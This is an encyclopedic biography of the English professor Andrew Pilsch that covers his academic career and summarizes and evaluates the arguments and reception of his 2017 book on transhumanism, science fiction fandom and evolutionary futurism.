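# Andrew Pilsch: Rhetoric Scholar and Historian of Transhumanism

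## Education and academic appointments

Andrew Pilsch is an associate professor of English at Texas A&M University who studies rhetoric, science fiction and digital media. Pilsch's best-known work, *Transhumanism* (2017), examines the arguments of people who expect and want technology to remake the human species.

Transhumanism can be studied in an English department because rhetoric, in the scholarly sense, is the study of how language and other symbols persuade and how they shape what an audience can imagine or do. A prediction about 2045 cannot be checked until then, but it can influence investors or frighten legislators long before, whether or not it comes true, and a rhetoric scholar can study those effects now. Pilsch draws on John Poulakos's 1983 article "Toward a Sophistic Definition of Rhetoric", which counts suggesting what is possible among rhetoric's basic tasks, alongside finding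 what suits the moment.

Transhumanism is the movement that seeks to use technology to take human beings beyond their present bodily and mental limits. Its members mostly define themselves by reference to the philosopher Max More, who in 1990 described a family of philosophies that aim to carry the evolution of intelligent life past its human form. His 1996 version named some of the means, including life extension, nanotechnology and drugs that act on the brain. Pilsch explains what was new by comparing it with older science fiction. The starship in *Star Trek* has marvellous equipment, but its crew are much like the audience. In a transhumanist future, people's lifespans, bodily shapes and ways of thinking have changed.

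Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970) warned that change was coming too fast for people to bear and described the result as a kind of disease. Most of the earliest transhumanist books appeared over the next ten years. Pilsch suggests that they were partly answering Toffler, which would explain why their tone is combative in places and soothing in others. In *Man into Superman* (1972), Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), claimed to be baffled by people who would not concede that living is better than dying. As a rhetorician, Pilsch studies how this bafflement affects readers rather than whether frozen tissue can recover, and finds a moral demand in it: if the technology exists, why would anyone choose to die?

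Other rhetoricians have also studied transhumanism. In *The Holism ± Reductionism Dialectic and Transhumanism's Terministic Screens*, Frye uses the ideas of Kenneth Burke, a twentieth-century American theorist of rhetoric, to analyze transhumanist writing, and questions its assumption that technology is leading humanity toward utopia.

Posthumanism is mostly distinct from transhumanism, despite the similar name. The word covers academic work that questions the idea of the human as a separate, rational, self-governing being, and many posthumanist scholars reject transhumanism. N. Katherine Hayles opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with an attack on the roboticist Hans Moravec, as a first example of the transhumanist habit of treating the body as obsolete. Cary Wolfe, in *What Is Posthumanism?* (2009), called transhumanism "an intensification of humanism", arguing that it inherits the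 Enlightenment's faith in reason and human perfectibility. Both camps also use the word "posthuman", but in different senses. According to Pilsch, transhumanists mean a being whom technology has altered, such as a person who lives for a thousand years, while many academics mean the condition of having moved beyond humanist thought, which requires no change to the body. Pilsch belongs professionally to the academic camp, but considers Wolfe's account of the transhumanists not entirely representative.

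### From Georgia Tech to Texas A&M

Pilsch began combining computing and the humanities as an undergraduate. In May 2005 the Georgia Institute of Technology awarded Pilsch two bachelor's degrees, one in computer science and the other in science, technology and culture, according to a curriculum vitae that Pilsch compiled around 2020. Pilsch recalls proposing a switch to English, being advised to finish computer science first, and later being glad to have done so, because without that training "none of this would make sense".

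Pilsch eventually chose English and went straight on to Pennsylvania State University, working there as a graduate teaching fellow from 2005 to 2011. Pilsch earned an MA in English in May 2007 and then a PhD, with a dissertation that was already about transhumanism. Penn State also gave Pilsch graduate awards in American literature (2006) and rhetorical studies (2010).

Sources disagree on the year of Pilsch's doctorate. Pilsch dates it to May 2011, and Texas A&M University's *Department of English*, the department's entry in the university catalog, also gives 2011. The college's profile page, Texas A&M University's *Andrew Pilsch*, gives 2012. The earlier date seems more likely because Pilsch gives a month and because it fits the 2011 move from graduate teaching fellow to fixed-term lecturer at Penn State. A thesis record from Penn State would settle the question.

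The lectureship lasted a year. In 2012 Arizona State University hired Pilsch as an assistant professor, usually the first rank on the way to a permanent post in an American university. Much of the committee work that Pilsch lists from Arizona concerned the digital humanities, which is humanities research and teaching that uses or studies computing. In 2013 Pilsch sat on the working group that wrote the founding document for the university's digital humanities initiative. The initiative led to a research centre called the Nexus Lab, and Pilsch served on its advisory group until 2015. Pilsch and the literary scholar Shawna Ross also wrote a grant application for a project called "Toward a Digital Henry James". The university's Institute for Humanities Research returned it for revision in spring 2013 and funded it in autumn 2014.

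In 2014, while in Arizona, Pilsch organized an informal reading group on global consciousness, a topic close to his transhumanism research. He named it after the "noösphere", the layer of shared thought that human beings have supposedly spread around the planet. The term is closely associated with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit thinker who features prominently in Pilsch's 2017 book.

Pilsch moved to Texas A&M as an assistant professor in 2015 and became an associate professor in 2018, the year after the book came out. The department was a reasonable fit, since its catalog lists digital humanities, rhetoric and science fiction among its fields and it offers undergraduates a minor in science fiction and fantasy. Pilsch convened the department's digital humanities working group from 2015 to 2017 and sat on its strategic planning committee from 2016 to 2019. Over roughly the same period,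 Pilsch also served on the executive committee of the Society for Literature, Science, and the Arts (2015 to 2017) and as an editor for digital projects and tools at the *Journal of Digital Literary Studies*.

Pilsch's stated interests have shifted a little. *Andrew Pilsch*, an author's note in Amodern from Pilsch's time as an assistant professor, mentions embodiment, online utopianism and "forms of digital rhetorical engagement". The later Texas A&M University profile still lists rhetoric, science fiction and digital humanities, and adds "Critical AI", humanities scholarship that examines artificial intelligence as a cultural and political matter as well as a technical one.

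### What the two kinds of training made possible

With a computing degree, Pilsch can build software and websites that most English professors would have to commission. Pilsch is the lead developer of coc-bibtex, a free add-on for the text editor Vim that reads a scholar's bibliography file and inserts citations as the scholar types. Another project is an open-access online edition of poems and manifestoes by the modernist writer Mina Loy. The edition's stated aim is to reproduce Loy's typography accurately on the web. The first chapter of Pilsch's 2017 book also discusses Loy as an early figure in the history it traces. In June 2018 Pilsch taught a workshop on JavaScript and web styling at the Digital Humanities Summer Institute in Victoria, British Columbia. JavaScript, the web's main programming language, is Pilsch's favourite, according to a profile on the code-sharing site GitHub.

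Programming also affected the writing of the book. Pilsch wrote the manuscript in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and the sciences, and tracked drafts with Git, which software teams use to record changes to code. This is partly a matter of taste, and many scholars without computing degrees use the same tools.

The training's contribution is clearer in a passage near the end of the book on the "Xenofeminist Manifesto", which the feminist collective Laboria Cuboniks put online in 2015. The collective wants feminism to reclaim universal principles, which many recent social thinkers had distrusted, but to keep them open to revision. Pilsch explains how a principle can be both universal and provisional by comparing it to continuous delivery, a software engineering practice in which a team releases working code early and often, tests it, and keeps improving it. The program is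 usable at every stage, even though it is never finished. On Pilsch's reading, the manifesto's universals work the same way. The manifesto itself compares them to open-source software, so any reader could find the general idea, but someone who has written software can more easily connect it to a specific working routine and see what that routine implies about revision.

Rhetoric also adds to Pilsch's technical knowledge. A programmer who hears that computing will transform the human species may want to know whether the technology can do it. Pilsch has the background to follow that discussion, and he chose a career in rhetoric, which studies what such claims persuade people to want.

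### Administrative posts

Pilsch became associate head of the English department in 2023 and was its acting, or interim, head in 2025. The clearest public evidence of the second post is a Texas A&M University job notice, *Academic Professional Track (Non-Tenure)*, which directed questions to Pilsch as "Acting Department Head and Search Committee Chair". The notice advertised two full-time lecturer positions in English, starting in January 2026, to teach mostly first-year writing, technical writing and writing about literature. The department wanted applications by 7 November 2025, so Pilsch held the post by then at the latest. The college's undated profile page lists Pilsch as associate department head.

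The headship had changed hands in a public dispute. In a statement of 9 September, *An Update from President Mark A. Welsh III*, the university president announced the removal of the college's dean and the head of English from their administrative positions, and the dismissal of a professor (Welsh, 2025). Welsh said the reason was that the college had kept teaching material that did not match a published course description, after a complaint about a summer course in children's literature. The Texas Tribune (2025) identified the removed head as Emily Johansen and reported that the complaint concerned the teaching of gender identity. Faculty members and advocates for higher education told the paper that the real cause was political pressure. Welsh resigned later that month.

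Welsh's statement and the newspaper's account don't mention Pilsch, and the job notice doesn't show when or on what terms Pilsch became acting head, or what Pilsch thought about the affair. The notice does show Pilsch doing an ordinary part of an acting head's job, finding people to teach writing classes in the spring.

Texas A&M University has since named Mikko Tuhkanen, a professor of English, as head of the department from the autumn semester of 2026. If Pilsch was still acting head at that point, the appointment would have ended that role. It is unclear whether Pilsch then returned to being associate head. Pilsch has held the faculty rank of associate professor since 2018.

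## How Pilsch came to write about transhumanism

The titles of three conference papers from Pilsch's years as a graduate student suggest that Pilsch came to transhumanism through science fiction and Marxist literary theory. The titles, listed in Pilsch's curriculum vitae, allow only guesses about what each paper argued.

In 2006 Pilsch presented "Revising Tomorrow: the Historical Present, Telecommunications, and Capitalism in Nova and Neuromancer" at a University at Buffalo symposium on the novelist Samuel Delany. Workers in Delany's *Nova* (1968) plug themselves into the machines they run, and the hacker in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) does much the same with a global computer network. Pilsch's title suggests a focus on communications and capitalism, though either novel could support a paper on transhumanism. "Utopia.com: Fredric Jameson and Piracy Online" followed in 2007, on a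 theorist who would become central to the book. The word "transhumanism" first appears in 2009, in "He Called It 'Utopia': Jameson's Social and Vedic Transhumanism". Pilsch gave both Jameson papers at meetings of the Society for Literature, Science, and the Arts.

### Jameson's idea of utopia

In *Archaeologies of the Future* (2005), the American Marxist critic Jameson treats utopia as a method of imagining life beyond capitalism, rather than as a place or a plan. He makes the impossibility of building a utopia, which people usually consider a fault, part of the idea. As Pilsch reads him, the fantasy can inspire political change in the present but is never realized. Pilsch writes "Utopia" with a capital letter for this process and keeps the lowercase word for naive speculation.

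Jameson also writes about the "Utopian enclave", a part of ordinary life in which people invest these hopes. Pilsch's examples are money, for the writers of early modern utopias, and the internet in the early 1990s. An enclave stops inspiring such hopes once people come to see it as just another everyday arrangement. In the 2007 paper, Pilsch may have considered whether online piracy was an enclave of this kind, though the title alone doesn't make this clear. In a note in the book, he credits Peter Lamborn Wilson's *Pirate Utopias*, a history of pirate communities, with inspiring his term "fan utopias" and much of the thinking behind it.

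Pilsch connects Jameson to transhumanism through a passage in *Postmodernism* (1991), in which Jameson described getting lost in the lobby of the Bonaventure Hotel in Los Angeles and wrote that such architecture was like "an imperative to grow new organs". Other critics take this as a metaphor for learning to think politically about a global economy too large to picture. Pilsch asks what would follow if Jameson meant it literally, and constructs a "transhuman Jameson" who wants human bodies and minds to evolve in response to their media.

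This is a stretch as an account of what Jameson believed. In the same passage, he calls the new dimensions of the body "perhaps ultimately impossible", and his own remedy was "cognitive mapping", a way for people to work out where they stand in the world system. Pilsch accepts that the reading goes against some of Jameson's statements about his own work. But it gives Pilsch a reason to read transhumanists as utopian writers, even though most of them reject the label. The 2009 title suggests that he had at least the beginnings of this argument eight years before the book.

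### The dissertation and its committee

Pilsch says the book exists because of two teachers, Richard Doyle and Jeffrey Nealon. Doyle, who writes about the rhetoric of the life sciences, directed Pilsch's dissertation. He and Pilsch were sitting on folding chairs in a field in rural Pennsylvania, drinking herbal tea, when Doyle casually asked, "why don't you write a history of transhumanism?" Pilsch gives no date for the conversation but says it set the course of everything since, so it probably took place before the 2009 paper.

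Pilsch also credits Doyle with helping to turn a "tangle of interests" into one project and with pointing him toward the mystical writers who appear throughout the book. That may help explain why the 2009 title includes the word "Vedic," which refers to the oldest Hindu scriptures. Pilsch calls Doyle's *Wetwares* (2003) in many ways the precursor to *Transhumanism*. Doyle had already covered Ettinger's writing on cryonics so thoroughly that Pilsch decided not to discuss it at length.

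Nealon, a literary theorist, taught a seminar on Jameson, and Pilsch says the book would have been a different project without it. If the seminar prompted the 2007 paper, it took place within roughly Pilsch's first two years at Penn State. Pilsch still disagrees with Nealon about Jameson's "mutation," which Nealon, like some other critics, reads metaphorically.

The other committee members were Mark Morrisson, a scholar of modernism who has written about occultism and early atomic science, and Robert Yarber, a painter. Morrisson's interests are close to the subject of the book's first chapter, modernism and mystical ideas of evolution, but Pilsch mentions neither him nor Yarber in the acknowledgments.

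The dissertation's title was "Transhumanism: Evolutionary Logic, Rhetoric, and the Future". The book replaced "evolutionary logic" with "evolutionary futurism" and added the word "utopia" to the subtitle. Judging by the papers of 2007 and 2009, this was more likely a change of emphasis than a new interest in utopia. But Pilsch does say that the book's "ultimate lesson", that people are more interesting than machines, "is not where I started from".

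### The superman boom

Judging by Pilsch's publication list, the first part of the project to be published was an article in *Science Fiction Studies* in November 2014. A different version became the book's second chapter. The book's copyright page lists the article as "Fan Utopias and Self-Help Supermen", with a subtitle about political utopianism in wartime science fiction. The curriculum vitae and Arizona State University's publication record both have "Self-Help Supermen" as the main title and begin the subtitle with "The Politics of Fan Utopias", which is almost certainly the published wording. The title on the copyright page may be left over from a draft.

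The article and the chapter are about the "superman boom," a wave of American magazine stories about genetically evolved superhumans that began in the late 1930s. Many of them ran in *Astounding Science Fiction* under its editor, John W. Campbell. Earlier magazine science fiction, associated with the editor Hugo Gernsback, had promised that inventions and wider scientific knowledge would improve society. Pilsch argues that this hope failed in two ways. General Motors turned it into corporate advertising with its "Futurama" exhibit at the New York World's Fair, and Nazi Germany showed that a technologically ambitious state could be murderous. Writers then began to see human beings, with their appetite for power and hierarchy, as the obstacle to a better future, so they imagined better people.

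The model for these stories was A. E. van Vogt's novel *Slan*. Pilsch dates its serialization in *Astounding* to 1939, but it ran from September to December 1940. The slans are a hunted minority of stronger, cleverer, telepathic humans, supposedly named after their creator, Samuel Lann. The police kill the mother of the young hero, Jommy Cross, who grows up in hiding and searches for others of his kind. Van Vogt describes Jommy's weapons and armored car at length, and he brings the same relish to the joining of minds when Jommy finally meets another slan, Kathleen Layton. Pilsch takes this as a sign of a genre in transition, in which writers now sold an improved human body the way they had once sold gadgets.

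Campbell and van Vogt also looked for ways to produce such people outside fiction, which is why the article's title includes "self-help". Van Vogt took up General Semantics, Alfred Korzybski's program for training people not to confuse words with the things they stand for, and wrote a superman novel around it. Campbell published L. Ron Hubbard's *Dianetics* in *Astounding* in May 1950. According to Pilsch, van Vogt served as the Dianetics organization's first treasurer and left when it became the Church of Scientology. In an editorial, Campbell compared psychic powers to a river above a city. In his analogy, merely damming the river eventually causes a flood, while an engineer who understands it can use it to run turbines. Pilsch grants that all this may look silly now, but he treats it as an attempt to engineer human potential the way earlier enthusiasts had hoped to manage technology.

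### Slan Center and the Cosmic Circle

Some readers saw themselves in the slans. In 1943 Al and Abby Lu Ashley and two other fans set up a shared house in Battle Creek, Michigan, which became known as the Slan Shack. "Fans are slans" became a slogan. Dal Coger, who was there when the idea of a larger settlement came up, later recalled that nobody seriously believed fans were mutants. They wanted company and a place where talking about science fiction didn't seem odd. Pilsch notes that wartime housing was also scarce, so the novel was only part of the reason for sharing a house.

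The Ashleys' larger plan was Slan Center, which they set out in their amateur magazine *En Garde* in June 1943. They proposed to buy a city block for between three and five thousand dollars and put homes around its edge. A communal building in the middle would hold a library, a meeting hall and a publishing office, along with central heating and perhaps a small power plant. These mundane details matter to Pilsch because they suggest the plan was more than a daydream. The Ashleys also had political hopes, and wrote that fans might one day be "a group to be reckoned with".

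Fans had tried organized politics before. *A popular front, a popular future*, a thesis on radical science fiction in the 1930s, describes a group that embraced Communism and hoped to politicize the genre and its readers. Pilsch reports that the fan organizer Donald Wollheim wanted to affiliate fandom with the American Communist Party.

Claude Degler's politics were harder to classify. Degler hitchhiked around the country from about 1943 to 1947, founding fan clubs and producing many badly typed magazines for a movement called the Cosmic Circle. Its program, which Degler called "fanationalism", included a worldwide organization, a fan culture with its own music and "books for fan children", and a camp in the Arkansas mountains. Degler also said that members were "actual mutations of the species" and, according to fan historians, wanted them to breed a superior humanity.

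One of Degler's magazines reached Raymond Palmer, the editor of *Amazing Stories*, who thought talk of a super race sounded like Nazism. Palmer threatened to shut fans out of his letter columns and to stop donating original artwork to their auctions. Some fans told him to mind his own business, but others hurried to assure him that Degler didn't speak for them, and Palmer softened the ban. Two of the main fan organizations later revoked Degler's membership. Pilsch warns that most surviving accounts come from people who wanted Degler gone, and that Degler invented much of the Cosmic Circle's following.

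Pilsch argues that the scandal also ended Slan Center. That is hard to reconcile with Pilsch's own chronology, in which the proposed site moved to Los Angeles with the Ashleys after the war. Palmer had made his threat earlier, in 1943. The scandal may have made the plan harder to promote, but money and the difficulty of moving dozens of people onto one block could have stopped it anyway.

### Fiction as a source of utopian practice

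The critic Brian Attebery sees little utopian promise in any of this, because he thinks a utopia improves everyone together through shared institutions, while a superman evolves alone and returns, if at all, as a ruler. Pilsch concedes part of the point, since Jommy wants to use telepathy to control the minds of people who hate slans. But he replies that *Slan* is also about scattered individuals learning to organize, and that its readers responded by planning a communal library, not by trying to rule anyone. This is a better defense of the readers than of the novel, and it leaves open who would have governed whom if fans had ever become the group the Ashleys imagined.

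Pilsch concluded in *Self-help supermen* (2014), according to the article's abstract, that the association with Nazism made fanationalism politically unsustainable, but that the sense of community from those years helped to shape modern fandom. On this account, the stories produced a lasting subculture, though not a new society or species.

The book chapter connects the same history to a dispute about transhumanism, a word that doesn't appear in the article's abstract. In 2004 the political theorist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the most dangerous idea in the world and, in the same essay, dismissed it as science fiction taken too seriously. He worried that enhancement would divide humanity into unequal kinds and so destroy the shared human essence on which he thinks equal rights depend. Pilsch points out that governments were already taking such fiction seriously. In his 2006 State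 of the Union address, President George W. Bush asked Congress to ban the creation of "human–animal hybrids".

Pilsch uses Degler to test how seriously anyone can take a story. Other fans could enjoy calling themselves slans, but Degler concluded that making slans meant breeding them. To explain the fans' horror, Pilsch borrows from the queer theorist Lee Edelman, who argues that politics conducted in the name of "the child" only reproduces the existing order. Pilsch associates Degler with futures that disrupt that order. But Edelman's argument fits Degler poorly, because Edelman's alternative is sexuality that doesn't aim at reproduction, whereas Degler wanted superior children and books for them to read. Pilsch also gives a simpler explanation for the fans' revulsion, which is that the country was at war with a regime that preached racial breeding.

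Pilsch acknowledges the fascist echoes, and finds the Ashleys' line about strength in union as alarming as anything Degler wrote. The chapter still ends by agreeing with half of Fukuyama's complaint, that transhumanism is science fiction, and insisting that science fiction deserves to be taken very seriously. Pilsch defends the genre because it can make people believe that society could be radically different. *Speculative Whiteness*, a later book about the far right's use of science fiction, complicates that defense. It describes white nationalists who also speculate about supermen and space explorers, and who take from the genre the lesson that a fascist world is possible.

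## What the book Transhumanism argues and how reviewers responded

One chapter of *Transhumanism*, which the University of Minnesota Press published in 2017, covers the superman boom. In the rest of the book, Pilsch traces the same kind of argument from poets writing around the First World War to captioned cat pictures on the internet. The organized transhumanist movement began only in the 1970s, so many of the people he discusses never heard of it.

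They belong in one history because Pilsch treats transhumanism as a way of arguing, or "rhetorical mode". The term comes from the rhetoric scholars Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who used it for how phrasing makes facts seem more or less certain or important. For example, a biologist might report that an experiment lengthened the lives of some mice, while a transhumanist might present the same finding as the beginning of the end of death and so also tell listeners what to want. Pilsch accepts that committed transhumanists are few, but thinks their way of arguing reaches many more people, such as members of the "quantified self" movement, who log data about their own bodies and try to improve the numbers.

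Pilsch uses the term "evolutionary futurism" for the longer tradition of writers who present technology as an evolutionary pressure that is remaking the human species. His opening example is John von Neumann, the mathematician after whom the design of most modern computers is named. Late in life, von Neumann described both organisms and computers as assemblies of simple parts. The vacuum tubes in his machines were unreliable, so he looked for ways to organize them that would make the whole more reliable than its parts. Later writers concluded that life is a process that could run on other hardware, and some transhumanists now hope to copy their minds into computers. Pilsch sees this as the typical pattern, in which people build a machine, begin to see themselves in its terms, and then expect to change.

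The example is a little thin, because the remarks Pilsch quotes are about how organisms and machines work, and none of them predicts a new kind of human being. He gives only one sentence to better evidence, a conversation between von Neumann and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam that the inventor and futurist Raymond Kurzweil cites as the first mention of a technological "singularity".

### From new philosophies to food supplements

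Pilsch argues that earlier evolutionary futurists cared most about the new philosophies and social orders that would follow once people had overcome their limits, while today's transhumanists have become fixated on technology. He thinks this is partly for the sake of credibility. Talk of leaving the human species behind sounds unhinged, so transhumanists who want to be taken seriously drop the strange parts and talk about products.

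Pilsch's examples are funny. The futurist FM-2030 filled more than two hundred pages of *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) with magazine-style quizzes, including "How High Tech Is Your Attention Span?" Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman wrote a guide to staying alive until life-extension technology arrives, and founded a company that sells green tea extract and melatonin to people trying to live that long. A transhumanist told Pilsch on Twitter that the movement was just people who wanted to use technology to help people.

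Pilsch objects to all this on political grounds. He draws on his former teacher Jeffrey Nealon and the Italian Marxist Franco Berardi, who argue that capitalism now profits from people's minds and identities as well as their physical labor. On that account, people who buy longevity pills to become transhuman mainly become part of a market.

Pilsch wants to recover the utopian side of transhumanism, although most transhumanists deny that it has one. Max More coined the word "extropia" because he thought a utopia was finished and static, whereas transhumanists seek endless progress toward a goal that keeps moving away. Pilsch replies that this is very close to what Jameson means by utopia. Twentieth-century socialists put their utopian hopes in the state, but many theorists now think the welfare state has failed as a utopian experiment, so Pilsch proposes starting again with the human body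 and mind.

Pilsch's argument doesn't require the forecasts to come true. He describes the introduction as a defense of transhumanism "as an avenue of intellectual inquiry", and calls every imagined future "a linguistic mirage". Still, he recommends transhumanist ideas to political thinkers as well as historians, calling them a goldmine for radical thought.

### Pilsch's replies to the critics

Hayles objected to Moravec partly because of his timing, since feminist scholars were just then using the body to contest patriarchy. Pilsch responds at scattered points in the book, and he comes close to agreeing with her about mind uploading. He finds it odd that people expect to move into a computer and carry on much as before. He also points to parts of the tradition in which the body matters a great deal, including a Mina Loy poem about childbirth. These examples show that an evolutionary futurist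 needn't despise the body, but they don't answer Hayles's objection to Moravec. Pilsch also treats the idea of life as information that can change containers as key to contemporary transhumanism, and Hayles criticizes that idea in her book.

Pilsch answers Wolfe's charge that transhumanism is only humanism intensified by citing More, who called humanism "a major step in the right direction" but thought many of its values were out of date. Pilsch argues that if technology changes how long people live and how they think, a philosophy built around the old human being can't simply carry over. This answer is fair for the more radical writers but weaker for the movement as a whole, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of its best-known members, claims Enlightenment roots for transhumanism and stresses individual liberty and concern for everyone's welfare. Wolfe could have quoted that as evidence.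 Pilsch sees the problem and remarks that Bostrom calls for an end to the human while keeping humanist commitments.

Pilsch takes the most trouble over the religious objection. Its popular form is a joke, "The Rapture of the Nerds", which he credits to the science fiction writer Charles Stross. The joke likens people who await the Singularity to Christians who wait for Christ to take them to heaven. The Singularity is the expected moment when machine intelligence outstrips human understanding and change becomes too fast to foresee. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the link between technology and religion back to the Middle Ages. He argued that people in the West have since then given practical inventions spiritual meaning and hoped to regain a lost human perfection through them. He discussed nuclear weapons, space travel, artificial intelligence and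 genetic engineering as examples, but not transhumanism itself.

Pilsch says that transhumanism changes Noble's story in two ways. First, it puts the technology inside the body. The inventions Noble discusses mostly stay outside it and satisfy religious longings by analogy, as when a rocket recalls the saints rising to heaven. Life extension would make its users literally immortal. The biologist Aubrey de Grey suggested in 2005 that a person might swing indefinitely between a biological age of 20 and one of 25.

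The other change is what the bioethicist Nicholas Agar calls radical enhancement, which means raising human abilities far beyond what is now possible. Agar's test is whether spectators can still imagine themselves doing what they watch. They can imagine running like the sprinter Usain Bolt, whose body is recognizably like theirs, but not like the Flash, a comic-book hero who runs fast enough to travel through time. Agar considers this a reason to stop enhancement near Bolt's level, a view many transhumanists regard as nostalgia.

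Both distinctions are real, but they don't answer the charge. Hoping for eternal life from an injection is a more literal faith than feeling uplifted by a rocket, and Pilsch himself writes of "literal godhood". He seems to know this, since he calls transhumanism a mutation of Noble's religion and never quite says it is something else. Later he argues that transhumanism can't be a science, because its believers can always say that a failed prediction will still come true. He compares it instead to magic, in the older sense of using words and shared belief to bring about a desired world.

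His evidence for that argument is partly wrong. Pilsch says that the date of the Singularity gets later with each of Kurzweil's books, but Kurzweil predicted 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). A forecast with a fixed date can be proved wrong, though Pilsch may well be right that its believers wouldn't admit it.

### Nietzsche's modernist readers

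The first chapter begins with a dispute about transhumanism's intellectual origins. Bostrom had written that transhumanism resembles Friedrich Nietzsche's philosophy only superficially and owes at least as much to the liberal utilitarian John Stuart Mill. The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner disagreed in 2009. Most of the transhumanists who replied to him in the *Journal of Evolution & Technology* rejected any association with Nietzsche, some because the Nazis had used his work.

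Pilsch sides with Sorgner. He reads Nietzsche's term *Übermensch*, often translated "superman", as meaning whatever comes after humanity, not a powerful individual. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Ullrich Haase, in which an ape thinks about the end of its own species. The ape could call its successor "the overape" but could not say what it would be like. Pilsch claims that nobody could have imagined the future as this sort of break without Nietzsche. That is probably too strong, since the English writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863, twenty years before *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, that machines would succeed human beings as the dominant form of life.

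Loy took up the idea in Florence, among the Italian Futurists. Their leader, F. T. Marinetti, loved fast cars and predicted a mechanical species that would be "cruel, omniscient, and warlike". In Loy's "Parturition" (1914), a woman in labor feels her pain widen until she is one with a cat giving birth outside and with the flies swarming on a small carcass. Pilsch connects the poem to "cosmic consciousness", the psychologist Richard Bucke's name for a third stage of mental evolution. In Bucke's account, animals have simple awareness, human beings are also aware of themselves, and a few people have become aware of the life and order of the whole universe. In the later *Songs to Joannes*, Loy imagines children born of "unnatural selection" whose speech nobody can interpret, which suggests that an overhuman would be hard to recognize and impossible to translate.

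P. D. Ouspensky, a Russian mystic trained in mathematics, offered something closer to a program. He warned readers of Darwin that evolution doesn't guarantee improvement, and that people who wait for it to save them have only replaced God with natural selection. He thought they would have to experiment on their own consciousness, and that many of the experiments would fail. Pilsch calls this mental and spiritual strand "inner transhumanism" and uses it to criticize today's movement for planning new bodies without asking whether the people who get them will be able to understand the world they wake up in.

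In the chapter's weakest passage, Pilsch tries to give this a basis in biology. Biologists disagree about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, which they call "units of selection". Pilsch reviews the debate over altruism, in which some argue that a tribe of self-sacrificing members could outcompete a selfish one, then suggests that cosmic consciousness might itself be a unit of selection. But a unit of selection has to vary and leave descendants, so a state of mind could at most be a trait that selection favors.

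### Suffering and the Singularity

In Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003), a technological explosion gives people almost anything they ask for. They ask for food and guns, and one citizen becomes half rabbit and half battle tank. Visiting aliens who have stockpiled philosophies for such occasions complain that nobody ever requests wisdom. Pilsch uses the scene to introduce the main question of his third chapter, whether transhumanists make the future look too easy.

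Pilsch's test case is abolitionism, the philosopher David Pearce's plan to end all suffering through genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Pearce has suggested, for example, that parents could choose embryos with mild versions of SCN9A, a gene that affects sensitivity to pain. He wants people to move between higher and lower levels of happiness, unlike the laboratory rat that presses a lever for pleasure until it drops. He argues that this variation would leave them more motivated than before.

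Pilsch contrasts this with an essay by the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, written as a dialogue between HE and SHE. HE points out that the sun will eventually destroy the earth, and that thought will end with it unless engineers can move human minds onto hardware that survives elsewhere. SHE replies that people think from inside a body and a world they only partly grasp, and that they think to relieve the pain of what they don't yet understand. SHE asks why a machine that never suffered would begin to think at all.

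Pilsch finds this persuasive, but concludes that it complicates Pearce's plan rather than defeating it. That seems right, because Lyotard's discomfort is very different from toothache or despair, and Pearce could reply that a drop from great happiness to mild happiness would serve the same purpose. The disagreement then depends on whether a creature that has never felt bad would treat a smaller pleasure as a problem to solve, which neither Lyotard's argument nor Pearce's facts about dopamine settle.

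Pilsch looks for a middle course in Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit paleontologist whose church suppressed his writings during his lifetime. Teilhard thought that matter on earth had grown steadily more complex, first as rock, then as life, and then as thought. He believed aircraft and undersea cables were drawing separate minds together into the noösphere. He expected this process to end in a single center, the "Omega" of the chapter's title, that would unite human personalities without erasing them. Pilsch values Teilhard because he sought a path beyond the human through suffering, whereas Pearce would remove suffering.

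The physicist Frank Tipler later tried to work out the engineering. He proposed that self-copying probes would spread intelligence through space until the whole universe worked as one computer, which could then reconstruct the dead from the present state of matter. Pilsch is generous in calling the scheme scientifically rigorous, because the computer would draw its energy from a universe that is collapsing unevenly, and in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Pilsch still prefers Teilhard because he thinks that Tipler, by removing the mysticism, lost much of the social hope that made the idea worth having. That preference doesn't depend on the physics.

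### Cats, accelerationism and xenofeminism

The fourth chapter is about art and internet culture. Pilsch discusses the "New Aesthetic", the artist James Bridle's label for the look of digital technology in the physical world, such as pixel patterns on solid objects. He also discusses LOLcats, photographs of cats with captions in mangled English. Pilsch reads these jokes as the beginnings of a shared language that doesn't depend on nationality, and as signs of "an emerging global intelligence", which is roughly Teilhard's idea of the noösphere.

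Raulerson (2019), in the *Books in Review* section of the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, found this reading largely persuasive but badly overtaken by events, because the far right had by then proved better than the left at using memes, which strip images of their context and give them new meanings. He admitted that Pilsch could hardly have foreseen this, and said he had once held similar hopes himself. The objection is about more than timing, because if a meme can carry any politics, its spread across borders shows that people are connected but is little evidence of what they will think together.

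The conclusion moves to contemporary politics. Pilsch is interested in left-wing accelerationism, the view that people can get past capitalism by pushing its technology further, for instance by automating work so that nobody has to do it. He combines this with xenofeminism, the technology-friendly feminism of the Laboria Cuboniks manifesto, and draws from them the goal of creating processes "for overcoming the limitations of all bodies and minds".

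The political theorist Sara Raimondi (2019) reviewed the book with two others on humanism in *An all-too-human future?*, for *Contemporary Political Theory*. She praised Pilsch for showing how varied transhumanism has been, but doubted that accelerationists have a way out of capitalism, because they expand its machinery without challenging the conditions that sustain it. She also thought that the "self-mastery" Pilsch recommends sounds individual, even though he wants it to be collective. This is a serious difficulty for Pilsch because he moves utopia from the state to the body, and so still needs a way for many people to act together, which a manifesto doesn't provide.

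Raimondi is less accurate about Pilsch's own position. She describes him as rejecting current theories about the end of the human, but in the passage she quotes, he only declines to dismiss transhumanists for not agreeing with those theories.

### The prize and the wider reception

*Transhumanism* won the 2017 Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies Book Prize. The University of California, Riverside, gives the prize for an outstanding scholarly book on the connections between popular culture, especially science fiction, and the culture of science and technology, according to SFRA Review's *Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies Book Prize 2019*. Raulerson already knew the subject, since his own book on transhumanism and science fiction had received an honorable mention for the same prize, according to File 770's *2014 SF & Technoculture Studies Award*.

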